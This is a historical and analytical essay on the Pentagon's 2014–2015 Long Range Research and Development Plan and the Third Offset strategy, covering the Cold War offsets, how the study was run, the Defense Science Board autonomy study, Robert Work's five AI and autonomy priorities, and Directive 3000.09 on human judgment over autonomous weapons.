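# The Pentagon's Long Range Research and Development Plan (2014–2015) and the Third Offset

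## Why the Pentagon wanted a third offset

The Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) was a study that the Office of the Secretary of Defense ran in 2014 and 2015 to find technologies that could give the United States a military edge over China and Russia around 2030. It was the technology arm of the Defense Innovation Initiative, a wider program, better known as the Third Offset, that Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the initiative. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, oversaw the study, and Stephen Welby, a senior systems engineering official, ran it. The Pentagon has kept most of the results secret. The public record is a modest number of documents and what participants have since told interviewers.

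An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military strength with a different kind of advantage instead of matching it. For example, a country with fewer tanks than its opponent looks for something that makes tanks matter less. Work and his colleagues called their effort the third because they counted two earlier offsets, both directed at the Soviet army in Europe during the Cold War.

### Two Cold War precedents

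President Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953. *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) recounts his estimate that the United States and its NATO allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. An army of that size was not feasible because Europe was still rebuilding and Eisenhower wanted to balance the budget. His "New Look" policy cut manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States then had a long lead. A smaller ground force would carry battlefield atomic weapons, backed by the threat of massive retaliation.

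As the Soviet arsenal grew, the United States lost its lead, and its threat to answer a conventional attack with atomic weapons became harder to believe. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had rough nuclear parity as well as the larger army. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 also alarmed planners. Israel lost 100 advanced aircraft in the first 18 days, many of them to new Soviet surface-to-air missiles (Tomes, 2015, *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth*). These losses raised the possibility that NATO's aircraft might not get through with their nuclear bombs even if a president ordered a strike.

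The Pentagon's advanced research agency (now DARPA) started the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) in the summer of 1973, according to Work. The later study was loosely modeled on it. The Department of Defense's *Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) Request for Information*, its public call for ideas in 2014, lists the three questions that the 1970s analysts worked on. They started with military needs, asking which capabilities could make a significant difference to the country's ability to cope with aggression. They then asked which weapons and support systems showed promise of supplying those capabilities more effectively, and finally which technology programs the Pentagon would have to start or expand to develop those systems.

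The resulting recommendations supported advanced sensors for guiding weapons, data links, high-mobility vehicles, better communications, cruise missiles and remotely piloted vehicles. Work reduces them to one idea, conventional weapons with "near-zero miss." A conventional warhead that reliably hits its target can do jobs that planners had reserved for nuclear ones.

The request for information also credits these recommendations with the core of American force structure over the following 30 years. That is a large claim from an office that was arguing for a follow-up effort. The recommendations gained senior support in 1977, when Harold Brown became Secretary of Defense and William Perry became his head of research and engineering, but funding took longer. Representative Randy Forbes said at a December 2014 hearing, which the House Armed Services Committee published as *The Role of Maritime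 and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy* (2015), that the new systems reached the field in useful numbers only with the Reagan buildup of the early 1980s.

The Pentagon developed stealth aircraft at the same time as the precision weapons, but in much greater secrecy. In 1974 DARPA asked five aircraft makers to study a plane that radar could barely detect. Lockheed was not one of the five, but it joined late and won the competition in April 1976. The Air Force began receiving Lockheed's F-117s in 1982. Stealth aircraft were meant to open gaps in Soviet air defenses by striking radars, missile sites and command posts without being tracked.

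### How a battle network works

A battle network links sensors, command posts and weapons so that they find, choose and strike targets together. Work likes to use Britain's air defenses of 1940 as an example. In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, an interview with Manea (2018), he divided them into four "grids." The sensor grid, made up of radar and human spotters, detected the German bombers. It reported to a command grid of hardened underground posts, where staff worked out where the bombers were heading and sent orders by radio and telephone. The effects grid of fighter squadrons, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons did the fighting. A fourth grid replaced lost aircraft and got downed pilots back into the air. The network kept the Luftwaffe from surprising the British, but British pilots still had to get within sight of the enemy and fire unguided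 bullets, most of which missed.

Assault Breaker, a demonstration program that DARPA ran for Brown and Perry, applied the same scheme to a land war, with a different final step. Airborne radar would detect Warsaw Pact armored columns forming up far beyond the front. Command posts would convert the radar tracks into targeting information, and ground-based missiles would then scatter anti-tank submunitions over the columns. Soviet plans depended on sending successive waves of armor to exploit any breach made by the first. The network was meant to break up the later waves before they arrived, without using nuclear weapons. A 1982 test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico succeeded.

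Guidance matters so much because a weapon that corrects its course in flight is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. An unguided shell strays more the farther it flies, so an army had to mass its guns or move closer. *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014) argues that an attacker with guided weapons needs to fire only enough to saturate the defenses, and can do so from scattered positions, so a small force may beat a much larger one. Guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the munitions the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War, about 30 percent of the air-to-ground weapons used against Serbia in 1999, and nearly 65 percent of all American munitions used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

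### A shrinking lead

Any country that builds its own sensors, command posts and guided missiles gets the same benefits, and a country that fears American intervention needs them to cover only the seas and airspace near home. By 2014, Work and others believed that China and Russia had built such systems. The Pentagon called the result anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (Martinage, 2014) defines anti-access as slowing or preventing the arrival of US forces in a region, or pushing their bases farther away, and area denial as restricting what those forces can do once they are there.

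Ylli Bajraktari, a former aide to Work, explained to Manea (2025), in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari*, how this affected the way the United States had fought since 1991. The "Desert Storm model" assumed that American forces could build up undisturbed for months at safe bases, then fight a methodical campaign under central command, with control of the air, sea and space largely taken for granted. Precision missiles threaten the buildup by targeting ports, airfields and carriers. Modern air defenses and anti-satellite weapons contest that control, and cyber and electronic attacks target the links that connect the network. According to Work and Brimley, Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases throughout East Asia and might soon reach Guam.

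The United States had lived with nuclear parity for decades, but Work argued that conventional parity should worry a country that has to cross an ocean before it can fight. A local opponent may expect to win before the Americans arrive in force, and may therefore risk a war. Work drew on a historical survey by James Lacey that links shifts toward parity with a higher chance of war, though Work put the point conditionally. He also limited the claim of parity to the two countries' "near abroads."

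The public documents establish what senior Pentagon officials believed about the American lead, but they contain no measurement of how much it had shrunk. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), a RAND Corporation account that draws heavily on interviews, describes a perception of a shrinking lead among American defense planners and leaves open how far intelligence assessments agreed with it. In 2014 the intelligence agencies had no consensus on treating China and Russia as strategic competitors, and the White House was still seeking friendlier relations with Beijing.

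### Work's route to the idea

Work had been familiar with this worry for years. After 27 years as a Marine Corps artillery officer, he joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Between 1995 and 2000, the center had helped the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment develop the Future Warfare 20XX series of wargames, in which the American side faced a large opponent, modeled on a rising China, whose guided weapons were as good as American ones. Work served as Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013 and then took over another think tank, the Center for a New American Security. There he and Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* on 22 January 2014. The title echoes the name of the wargames and leaves the year blank to avoid what Work and Brimley call "needless debate" over when the change would come.

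They argued that parity in guided weapons was only the first problem. They expected the American monopoly on these weapons to keep eroding, while the rising costs of personnel and of crewed ships and aircraft shrank the force. Advances in computing, artificial intelligence and robotics would make uncrewed systems cheaper and more autonomous, meaning better able to choose among courses of action without step-by-step human direction. Once everyone had guided weapons, the size of a force would matter again, and a military that could not afford enough crewed aircraft would need uncrewed ones. Government research had produced missiles and stealth during the Cold War, but commercial firms were now driving much of the relevant technology, and other countries could get it too.

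The historical framing came from Paul Kaminski, who had helped lead the development of stealth under Perry. In a recorded talk, dated on YouTube to the day *20YY* was published, Kaminski described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice. Work told Gentile and colleagues that he watched the video and then discussed the idea with Kaminski. After learning that the White House planned to nominate him as deputy secretary, Work also met Perry and Andrew Marshall, the long-serving director of the Office of Net Assessment.

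Work returned to the Pentagon on 1 May 2014. In June he and two aides, Bajraktari and Greg Grant, drafted five lines of effort:

- Strategy, which in practice meant a recommendation to treat China and Russia as competitors and potential adversaries instead of potential partners.
- Operational concepts, meaning new ways of fighting from each of the armed services.
- Innovation, including a revival of the 1970s LRRDPP.
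- Wargaming, to test what each technology or concept might be worth.
- Information management: which capabilities to reveal in order to deter, and which to conceal for use in a war.

The last item had a Cold War precedent. Tomes notes that the Pentagon talked openly about the purpose of Assault Breaker while hiding stealth almost completely. The account of the June drafting rests mainly on interviews that RAND held with Work and his colleagues in 2019, five years later.

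In October 2014, Work's old think tank published a report by Robert Martinage on what a third offset might buy. It starts from four operational problems: bases close to an opponent were open to attack, large warships were becoming easier to find and hit, aircraft without stealth were becoming easier to shoot down, and satellites were no longer safe. Martinage argued that competing "missile for missile" would cost too much. He proposed building on existing American strengths in uncrewed systems, long-range stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare and the integration of complex systems, and joining them in a "global surveillance and strike" network. The network would respond within hours, depend little on nearby bases and keep working if satellites failed.

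Martinage's list is mostly hardware. It includes a faster schedule for the new long-range bomber, stealthy uncrewed strike aircraft that could refuel in the air, more missile capacity on submarines, uncrewed undersea vehicles, new sea mines, alternatives to GPS, and railguns and lasers to make missile defense cheaper than attack. He also wanted the United States to field portable A2/AD networks of its own. Savings on personnel, infrastructure and older equipment would help pay for the program, and the network would not begin to operate before the mid-2020s. Martinage also proposed that the United States deter aggressors less by promising to reverse a conquest and more by threatening to stop it at the outset or punish them elsewhere.

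Martinage had served under Work at the Navy, and Pentagon officials suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Work had strongly influenced the analysis. If so, the report is a useful clue to Work's thinking in 2014, though it doesn't show what the classified study recommended.

At the December hearing, David Ochmanek of RAND supported the new effort but said it would not be enough by itself. He told the subcommittee that in RAND's wargames the American side often rushed in reinforcements to deter an attack, which gave the enemy valuable targets. New technology would not solve this problem without different basing, more capable allies and a bigger budget.

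### Does the history hold up?

The case for a third offset relied on the first two having worked, but that account is weaker than its advocates made it sound. Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a "First Offset." Harold Brown and a few others described their own policy as an offset, but Gentile and colleagues find that the numbered sequence is largely a later construction, developed most fully by advocates of the Third Offset. Kaminski did not number the episodes in his talk either, although Work credited him and Perry with the name "2nd Offset Strategy" in a speech published as the Department of War's *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*.

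The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so neither of the first two offsets was tested in the war it was designed for. Supporters of the second offset pointed to the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 as evidence that it worked. But Iraq was a different opponent from the Soviet Union, and later research attributes much of the victory to the weakness of the Iraqi army, the unity of the coalition and good logistics.

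Work replies that an offset is supposed to deter, so it should be judged by what Soviet planners thought. He says that a large Soviet wargame in 1979 suggested NATO could break up an invasion if the new weapons performed as advertised, and that in 1984 Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, judged guided conventional weapons roughly equal in effect to tactical nuclear ones. This is evidence that the second offset worried Soviet planners, but it does not show that NATO would have won or that Moscow would otherwise have attacked. Tomes, who also reads the strategy as deterrence, concedes that its return on investment is hard to assess for this reason.

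The analogy is also strained because the earlier offsets countered superior numbers, whereas by 2014 the opponents had learned to use the same kinds of weapons as the United States. The fact that technology could counter massed tanks does not show that it can counter an opponent who copies it, especially when the next technology is sold commercially.

Some of those involved think these objections miss the point of telling the story. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking US intelligence official, told the RAND researchers that Work wanted to give people "permission to think outside the lines," and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped. Grant says that Work took practical lessons from the 1970s: start from a specific military problem, lead from the top, and win the services over through small successes instead of ordering them to drop their existing programs. Those lessons can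 be sound even if the second offset would have failed in battle. But Work said in 2019 that he might have done better to stick with "Defense Innovation Initiative," or even the name of the research plan, because the name "Third Offset" had provoked so much resistance inside the Pentagon.

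## How the 2014–2015 research plan was run and what is known of its results

Hagel announced the revival of the 1970s study in a speech at Newport, Rhode Island, on 3 September 2014, as Fryer-Biggs reported in *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape* (2014). This was ten weeks before the event usually treated as the start of the Third Offset. Work and Kendall were to lead the new study together, according to *Technology strategy then and now* (2014), a commentary from Work's former think tank, the Center for a New American Security.

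At a weapons-testing conference in Virginia on 6 October, Kendall said he wanted the study to find the technologies behind "the next generation of dominance on the battlefield" and expected it to inform the next year's budget. DVIDS's *DoD Seeks Next-generation Technologies, Kendall Says* (2014), a Pentagon news story, lists four overseers: Welby; Alan Shaffer, the deputy head of research and engineering; Arati Prabhakar, the director of DARPA; and Katrina McFarland, the assistant secretary for acquisition.

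The LRRDP formally began with a memo Kendall signed on 29 October. He called the effort "of the highest priority" and told the whole department to support it immediately. DefenceTalk's *DoD Seeks Novel Ideas to Shape its Technological Future* (2015), a reprint of another Pentagon news story, quotes the memo and reports that Kendall wanted technology that could move into development programs within five years.

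On 15 November Hagel issued a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and presented it the same day at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The research plan was one part of the initiative, which also covered leadership training, wargaming, operational concepts and business practices. Gentile and colleagues date the Third Offset from that day. That is reasonable for the public program, but Kendall had issued his order 17 days earlier. President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech, as CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) recounts.

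The public call for ideas followed on 3 December, according to the procurement notice itself, the Department of Defense's *Long Range Research and Development Plan* (2014). The Pentagon story that quotes Kendall's memo dates the call to 28 January 2015.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon wanted ideas that could give the United States and its allies a significant military advantage around 2030 against a "peer or near-peer competitor," which it did not name. A proposed capability had to be ready to enter formal development, the stage at which engineers design a particular system for military use, within five to ten years. Kendall's memo had allowed only five years.

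The Department of Defense admitted three kinds of technology:

- Fairly mature technology, if someone had found a new way to use it that would produce "a fundamentally different type of system capability."
- Emerging technology that could mature quickly enough to offer something new.
- Technology from outside the defense world that the military could repurpose.

Each submission had to describe the military opportunity, the technology that would make it possible and how forces would use it. The limit was ten pages, not counting a cover sheet, a one-page summary and references. People could submit more than one paper. The first deadline was 14 January 2015, six weeks after publication, but the Pentagon reserved the right to keep the request open until 15 April. By late February it had extended the deadline twice. A month later, Shaffer said in a written statement to a House subcommittee that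 the request was still open to new ideas (Shaffer (2015), in *Statement Testimony of Mr. Alan R. Shaffer*).

A response to the Pentagon's request for information could lead directly to a conversation at most. Under federal procurement rules, such a response is not an offer, so the government cannot accept it to create a contract. The Pentagon would not pay for preparing a paper, and it did not promise to comment on one or even to acknowledge receiving it. Companies also had to accept that consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton, bound by non-disclosure agreements, might read what they sent.

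### The five working groups

The Pentagon set up a working group for each of the five study areas in Kendall's memo: space, undersea, air dominance and strike, air and missile defense, and "other technology-driven concepts." Public descriptions of the groups give little more than these titles. Welby did explain that the missile defense group had to work out how to live in a world where other countries also have guided weapons, and he wanted protection that the United States could afford. The group for other concepts was supposed to find commercial advances and work out how to integrate them, according to *Pentagon Launches New Future Weapons Research Effort* (2015), a notice from DTIC, the Pentagon's technical information center.

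Only government officials sat on the groups. People from industry and universities had helped conduct the 1970s study, but rules introduced since then prevented this. Welby explained in Federal News Network's *Pentagon casts wide net to build its next long-range technology strategy* that the groups would give formal advice to the Secretary of Defense. Outsiders could still brief them. The Pentagon's announcements named the study's overseers but not the groups' members. Welby told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "squads" of five or six people were reading the submissions. If there was one squad per area, some 25 to 30 officials did most of the reviewing.

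When a squad liked an idea, it would talk to the person or company behind it. The best ideas would then go to the new Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, in a report due by mid-summer 2015. Officials were not entirely consistent about the date. Welby at one point told reporters that the squads would report in March, but he may have meant an interim report. CHIPS's *DoD Long-Range Research and Development Plan* (2014), an official notice in a Navy magazine, says the final report would inform discussion of an offset strategy, the planning of science and technology programs, and the next budget.

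In practice, the next budget was the one for fiscal 2017, which the Pentagon would put together in the second half of 2015. Welby expected much of the work to involve setting priorities and moving money within a science and technology budget that the Pentagon had largely protected from cuts. He did not describe the study as a bid for a large new fund. Shaffer put the fiscal 2016 request for the science and technology budget at $12.3 billion. Welby also wanted to build prototypes quickly and test them in realistic conditions. The hope was to give new tools to some combat forces in five to seven years and make them available across the military in fifteen.

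### Where autonomy fitted in

None of the five groups had artificial intelligence or autonomy in its title, and the request did not contain the words "autonomy," "robotics" or "artificial intelligence." This is odd, because officials were stressing these fields elsewhere. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) quotes Hagel's speech at the Reagan forum, in which he singled out robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing for the research plan. Welby named machine autonomy and big data as key interests when he spoke to reporters early in 2015, and Lyle's *DoD Seeks Future Technology Via Development Plan* reports that he was also interested in human-computer interaction.

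A likely explanation is that the organizers sorted the study mostly by where and how forces fight, and autonomy applies to all of those categories. The form allowed for this overlap by letting submitters tick more than one category. But someone who read only the request would not have learned that the Pentagon particularly wanted ideas about autonomy.

A hypothetical firm sells software that lets warehouse robots divide up their work when they lose contact with the central computer. In December 2014 it proposes adapting the software for a group of small underwater vehicles that would search for submarines off a hostile coast. Radio barely works underwater, so the vehicles would have to divide up the search area and cover for failed vehicles without instructions from shore.

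The proposal fits the request well because an opponent with modern submarines is a near-peer and the software is a commercial product with a new military use. It would also meet the timetable if the firm could show that the vehicles might enter formal development by 2024. The firm would tick "undersea" and perhaps "other technology-driven concepts," then devote its ten pages to the search problem, the software and how a commander would use the vehicles. The Pentagon did not ask how anyone would test the vehicles or what would happen if they did something unintended, so the firm would not have to explain either.

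Small changes would have made the proposal unsuitable. The same vehicles, offered as a way to catch smugglers, would have had no obvious value against a near-peer. A slightly better autopilot for a drone already in service would have been mature technology, but hardly a fundamentally different capability. A machine able to take over a fleet commander's whole job would have been different, but in 2014 few reviewers would have believed it could enter development within ten years. A paper on a promising learning algorithm that didn't explain how forces would use it would have left out part of what the Pentagon required.

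Passing these tests would only have got the firm's proposal read. The Pentagon published no scoring system, so outsiders cannot tell how the squads compared a good autonomy proposal with, for example, a good proposal for a new missile.

### Fairy dust and the wide net

The best-known early attack on the initiative came ten days after Hagel's speech. *The Third Offset* (Carafano, 2014), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it a "fairy dust" strategy. Carafano argued that Pentagon leaders facing a gap between missions and money always promise efficiencies, ask for more money, or promise new technology. He thought Hagel had picked technology because promises of efficiencies were no longer credible and the president had not offered more money. Carafano objected that breakthroughs cannot be produced on demand and that rushing immature technology into service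 leads to delays and cost overruns. He also warned that a strategy built on one strength could fail all at once, and complained that the only detail Hagel had offered was two years of "planning to have a plan."

Carafano's objection to betting on inventions that nobody has made does not fit the study. He wrote before the request came out, and the request excluded technology that had no prospect of entering development within ten years, though the plan was still a bet. His point about money is harder to answer. Shaffer testified that spending on research and development, adjusted for inflation, had fallen from $88 billion in fiscal 2009 to $64 billion in fiscal 2015. Setting better priorities does not make up for losing $24 billion a year. Hagel admitted in his speech that resources were declining, and said only that he expected the initiative's effect on the budget to grow as it matured.

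In October 2014, before the formal launch, CNAS warned that a third offset might return to old habits, with planners focusing on a single enemy and buying elaborate weapons to fight it. It also doubted the Cold War analogy.

Defense Industry Daily's *Pentagon Releases Request for Information to Support Its Latest Offset Strategy* criticized the request as too vague to be useful. The article noted that when DARPA asks for radical ideas, it usually explains the technical problem in detail and describes what current systems can and cannot do. The Pentagon had instead published broad goals and a list of five areas that seemed to leave out land and cyber warfare. It published the request through the ordinary federal contracting system, where an innovative company with no defense business was unlikely to look. The article advised readers to expect few substantial proposals from outside the defense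 industry.

Welby defended the broad request by saying that the Pentagon did not know where the best ideas would come from. He argued that it needed to be a "fast follower" of commercial technology, and that a detailed list of requirements would have directed people toward the problems it already knew about. He also asked his own staff to start from scratch instead of from current programs. The technologies of the second offset had lasted about 40 years, but he did not expect any new one to last as long, because competitors would catch up faster.

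By late February 2015 the Pentagon had received more than 300 responses. Welby said they came from small businesses and traditional defense sources, with "some from surprising places." This is better than the critics predicted, but the Pentagon did not publish a breakdown, so the responses could include dozens from commercial technology firms or almost none. Welby also told reporters that many of the ideas "are what you'd expect," but that a few had caused real excitement. He declined to discuss those few.

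### What is known of the results

Federal News Network reported on the day of the request that at least some of the final plan would probably remain secret. Gentile and colleagues gave the study barely a page in their history, explaining that its activities were classified. But they wrote that it arguably represented the essence of the Third Offset, and Work told them that he used "Third Offset" as shorthand for the study.

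The LRRDP report's recommendations are not public, and neither are the ideas the squads chose, their reasons for choosing them or how they ranked them. Even a declassified report might be incomplete. Kendall remarked in October 2014 that the classified version of the 1970s study does not mention stealth, which was then too secret to include. If the LRRDP treated its most sensitive programs the same way, they would be missing from its report too.

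Officials later said little about the study. In October 2015 Welby, by then acting head of research and engineering, gave defense contractors a briefing titled *DoD Research and Engineering* (2015). He listed the study as one part of the Defense Innovation Initiative and gave no findings. He put autonomy and robotics first in his list of "innovation opportunities" but did not connect that list to the study.

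On 24 February 2016, David Walker, the Air Force official in charge of science and technology, told a House subcommittee in written testimony that his fiscal 2017 program "has alignment to" the study's initiatives (Walker (2016)). This is the clearest sign that the study produced something, and it suggests that the initiatives were by then definite enough for a service to plan around. Walker did not name them in that passage, however, and "alignment" could mean either that the Air Force had changed its program or that it had relabeled work already under way.

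The subcommittee's chairman, Joe Wilson, called the research plan important at the same hearing but feared it was "too little too late." He doubted that major initiatives begun at the end of an administration would survive the next president's priorities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs* (2016).

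The budget shows roughly where the wider effort was heading. Welby told a Senate subcommittee in April 2016 (*Third Offset Technology Strategy*, 2016) that the Pentagon planned to invest $18 billion over five years in capabilities supporting a third offset. Because many of them were classified, he could describe the spending only in six broad categories. The amounts he gave add up to roughly $12 billion, which leaves about a third of the total unexplained. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some of the investments were "not visible in the budget, deliberately."

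Three of Welby's six categories resemble areas of the study: strike and air combat, defense against guided weapons, and undersea warfare. Space is not one of the six. The Pentagon planned to spend nearly $3 billion in total on human-machine teaming, which had no working group of its own, and on replacing complex systems with many cheaper ones working together. It planned to spend about as much on undersea warfare. Welby did not tell the senators which of these investments, if any, had come out of the study.

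## From the study to five AI and autonomy priorities, 2015–2016

On 14 December 2015, speaking at his former think tank, Work named five technological "building blocks" for a third offset. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, traced them to several reviews: the LRRDP, a Defense Science Board study of autonomy, a look at DARPA's programs, work on threats to American satellites, and a search for gaps in the Pentagon's own plans. He said the reviews agreed to a remarkable degree and that the theme of people and machines working together came up repeatedly.

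*Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) names only two sources, the LRRDP and the Board's study. The Board published its study, so readers can check what it contributed, but the only evidence for the LRRDP's contribution is Work's own account. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work credited the Board with the central idea, which was to counter rival battle networks by putting AI and autonomous systems into the American one.

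The LRRDP was also still under way. When Shawn Brimley asked how infantry would survive on a battlefield full of guided weapons, Work admitted that the Pentagon had studied this less than how to get forces into a region. He said it was studying the question in the next part of the plan. His answer supported critics of the 2014 request, who had complained that it seemed to leave out land warfare.

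### The Defense Science Board study

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. Only government officials could sit on the LRRDP's working groups, but the Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) had nearly 60 members, including people from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and several universities. One member was Paul Kaminski, whose talk had given Work the idea of offsets. Over six two-day sessions, the members heard briefings from the military, DARPA and companies such as Rolls-Royce and Israel Aerospace Industries. They then compared possible projects by the kinds of benefit each would demonstrate. They did not search exhaustively, and their conclusions are expert judgments rather than measurements.

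Kendall ordered the study in November 2014. The briefings ran from February to July 2015, the members stopped gathering information in August, and the report came out in June 2016. Two sources confuse these dates. In a passage about June to November 2014, Gentile and colleagues write that the study "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking, but it had no findings for him to read in 2014. The study's own chairs called it the "2014 Summer Study" in their cover memo.

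More probably, Work already had the idea, which he had argued for in *20YY*, and the Board strengthened his belief in it during 2015. He and Kendall, who led the initiative, both briefed the Board's members that March, before it reached its conclusions, so the agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than Work suggested.

The Defense Science Board classed a machine that only follows fixed rules as automated, not autonomous. The members expected autonomy to help most when decisions are urgent, data are plentiful and varied, communications are unreliable, many actions need coordinating, or the mission is dangerous or longer than people can endure. They concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value but admitted that this was hard to quantify. Robert Work told his audience that the members believed it "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it."

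The main obstacle was trust. A warehouse robot works in a building that its owner has arranged to suit it, but a military machine may have to work in an unmapped place against an enemy who is trying hard to fool it. A system that keeps learning also changes after its testers have approved it, so the Board wanted testing to continue throughout the system's use. The Pentagon was far from facing this problem on a large scale, because people still controlled most of its uncrewed vehicles remotely.

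Eleven of the 26 recommendations concern how the Pentagon designs, tests, buys and oversees autonomous systems. The Board thought these far more important than any single program. Because money was tight, it proposed ten demonstrations that could start immediately rather than major new programs. They included underwater vehicles that find and clear mines, software that searches captured documents and devices for urgent intelligence, and an automated response to cyberattacks. Each would show commanders what autonomy could do for them and try out the new testing and buying methods on a small scale.

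The remaining five recommendations are more ambitious "stretch problems." One concerns the master plan for a day's air attacks, which took 12 hours to produce and, for a large operation, as many as 40 to 50 people. The Board wanted software that could help produce a new plan within an hour of identifying the targets, at an estimated cost of $25 million a year.

Demonstrations were cheap and unlikely to threaten existing programs. They were also easy to praise and then forget, and the Board warned that they would be worth much less without the reforms.

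### The five priorities

Work's list starts with learning systems, which would find patterns in more data than analysts can read, and would react faster than people can. He hoped they would give early warning of operations like Russia's use of unmarked troops in Crimea. The machine would flag activity for a human analyst to examine. In a fast attack, it would do more than alert an analyst. Work's example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. It predicts where each rocket will land and does not intercept those that will hit empty ground, and Work said the machine makes those decisions.

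Iron Dome is a good example of delegation but a poor one of learning, because predicting where a rocket will fall is mostly a matter of physics. By the Board's definition, a system that applies a fixed rule to that prediction is closer to automated than autonomous. Work's other example illustrates learning better. When an American electronic-warfare aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew had to bring a recording home for specialists to study, and a countermeasure might follow much later. Two DARPA programs, ARC and BLADE, aimed to develop countermeasures during the flight.

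Human-machine collaboration means that a machine helps a person decide. Work liked to tell the story of a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and powerful chess machines. As *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) explains, the software advises but the human picks the move, which appeals to a military uneasy about robots that use lethal force. The story is now dated because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. Work's military example was the F-35 fighter's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft into one display for the pilot.

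In assisted human operations, a person does the job and the machine makes it easier. Work compared this to a car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane. Soldiers might get wearable electronics, displays in front of their eyes and perhaps exoskeletons. Work distinguished this from "enhanced" human operations, which change people themselves. He said that adversaries were pursuing enhancement, that this frightened him, and that the United States had yet to decide whether to follow.

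In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed systems fight together. The Army had already designed its Apache helicopter to operate with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy was pairing its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton. Work wanted to go from several operators for each drone to one commander for a swarm, who would set the task and let the machines divide it among themselves.

Finally, Work wanted network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons that could keep working under electronic and cyber attack. For example, the Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to navigate without GPS. "Semi-autonomous" implies that a person chooses the target, and Pentagon policy distinguished it sharply from "autonomous." But Work was careless with the distinction. Later in the speech he called the same category "autonomous weapons," and *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions*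 (2016), a report on a speech he gave that September, also drops the "semi."

### One attack, minute by minute

All five were supposed to run on a "learning network." Work illustrated it with a hypothetical American attack in which seven missiles fly toward a group of enemy ships and one climbs to observe the defenses. It detects something that is not in its library and reports back. A learning system suggests a response, the mission commander approves a change, and the next seven missiles fly with updated software.

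The network would matter even more in defense, where the enemy controls the timing. In a hypothetical attack, an opponent fires 40 missiles at an American air base on an island, and the first will arrive in 12 minutes.

Before the launch, learning software detects in satellite images that missile trucks have left their garrison and alerts an analyst, who might not have reached those images until the next day. The base uses the extra hours to scatter its aircraft. Once the missiles are in the air, the software combines the tracks from several radars, picks out likely decoys and predicts that 15 of the missiles will fall in the sea. This takes seconds, while officers comparing screens and telephoning each other might use up half of the 12 minutes. Collaboration software then shows the commander three ways to use the available interceptors. The commander protects the runway and the fuel tanks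 and leaves an empty barracks undefended, without waiting for the staff to work out the options.

Assisted operations save time on the ground, because each mechanic's headset shows the nearest shelter and nobody has to wait for a radio call. Jamming then blinds the main radar. A fighter pilot on patrol sends an accompanying drone to fill the gap, which is much quicker than launching another aircraft. The interceptors, which are the semi-autonomous weapons, take new tracking data in flight, so the defenders can correct a shot before it misses. Before the second wave arrives, the network has sent other bases instructions for recognizing the decoys.

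*Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* reports that Work wanted to "buy back the time" for people to make decisions. Saving that time depends on a working network, which an opponent would try to break first. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" in the Pentagon that anyone could perfect and protect such a network, and replied that careful design and defenses that could learn made it possible. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, recalls the Army's discouraging experience with Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles and other equipment that it planned to link through one network. In 2008 independent reviewers called the stability of that network an unresolved problem, and the Secretary of Defense canceled the program a year later.

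Faster decisions may also leave people no time to catch mistakes, such as the software taking a real warhead for a decoy. They would not give the defenders more interceptors either. Hasik points out that, without lasers or railguns, the defenders would have a limited number of rounds, which often cost more than the missiles they are meant to stop.

### Who decides to shoot

The Pentagon already had a policy on machines that choose targets. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not define "appropriate." Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. A semi-autonomous armed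 drone that loses communications must not select new targets.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as a human supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

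Work's remarks on defense are close to the directive. He told Eliason that the military might let machines decide in cyber defense, electronic warfare and probably missile defense, because human reactions would be too slow. But the directive does not apply to cyber systems, one of his main examples.

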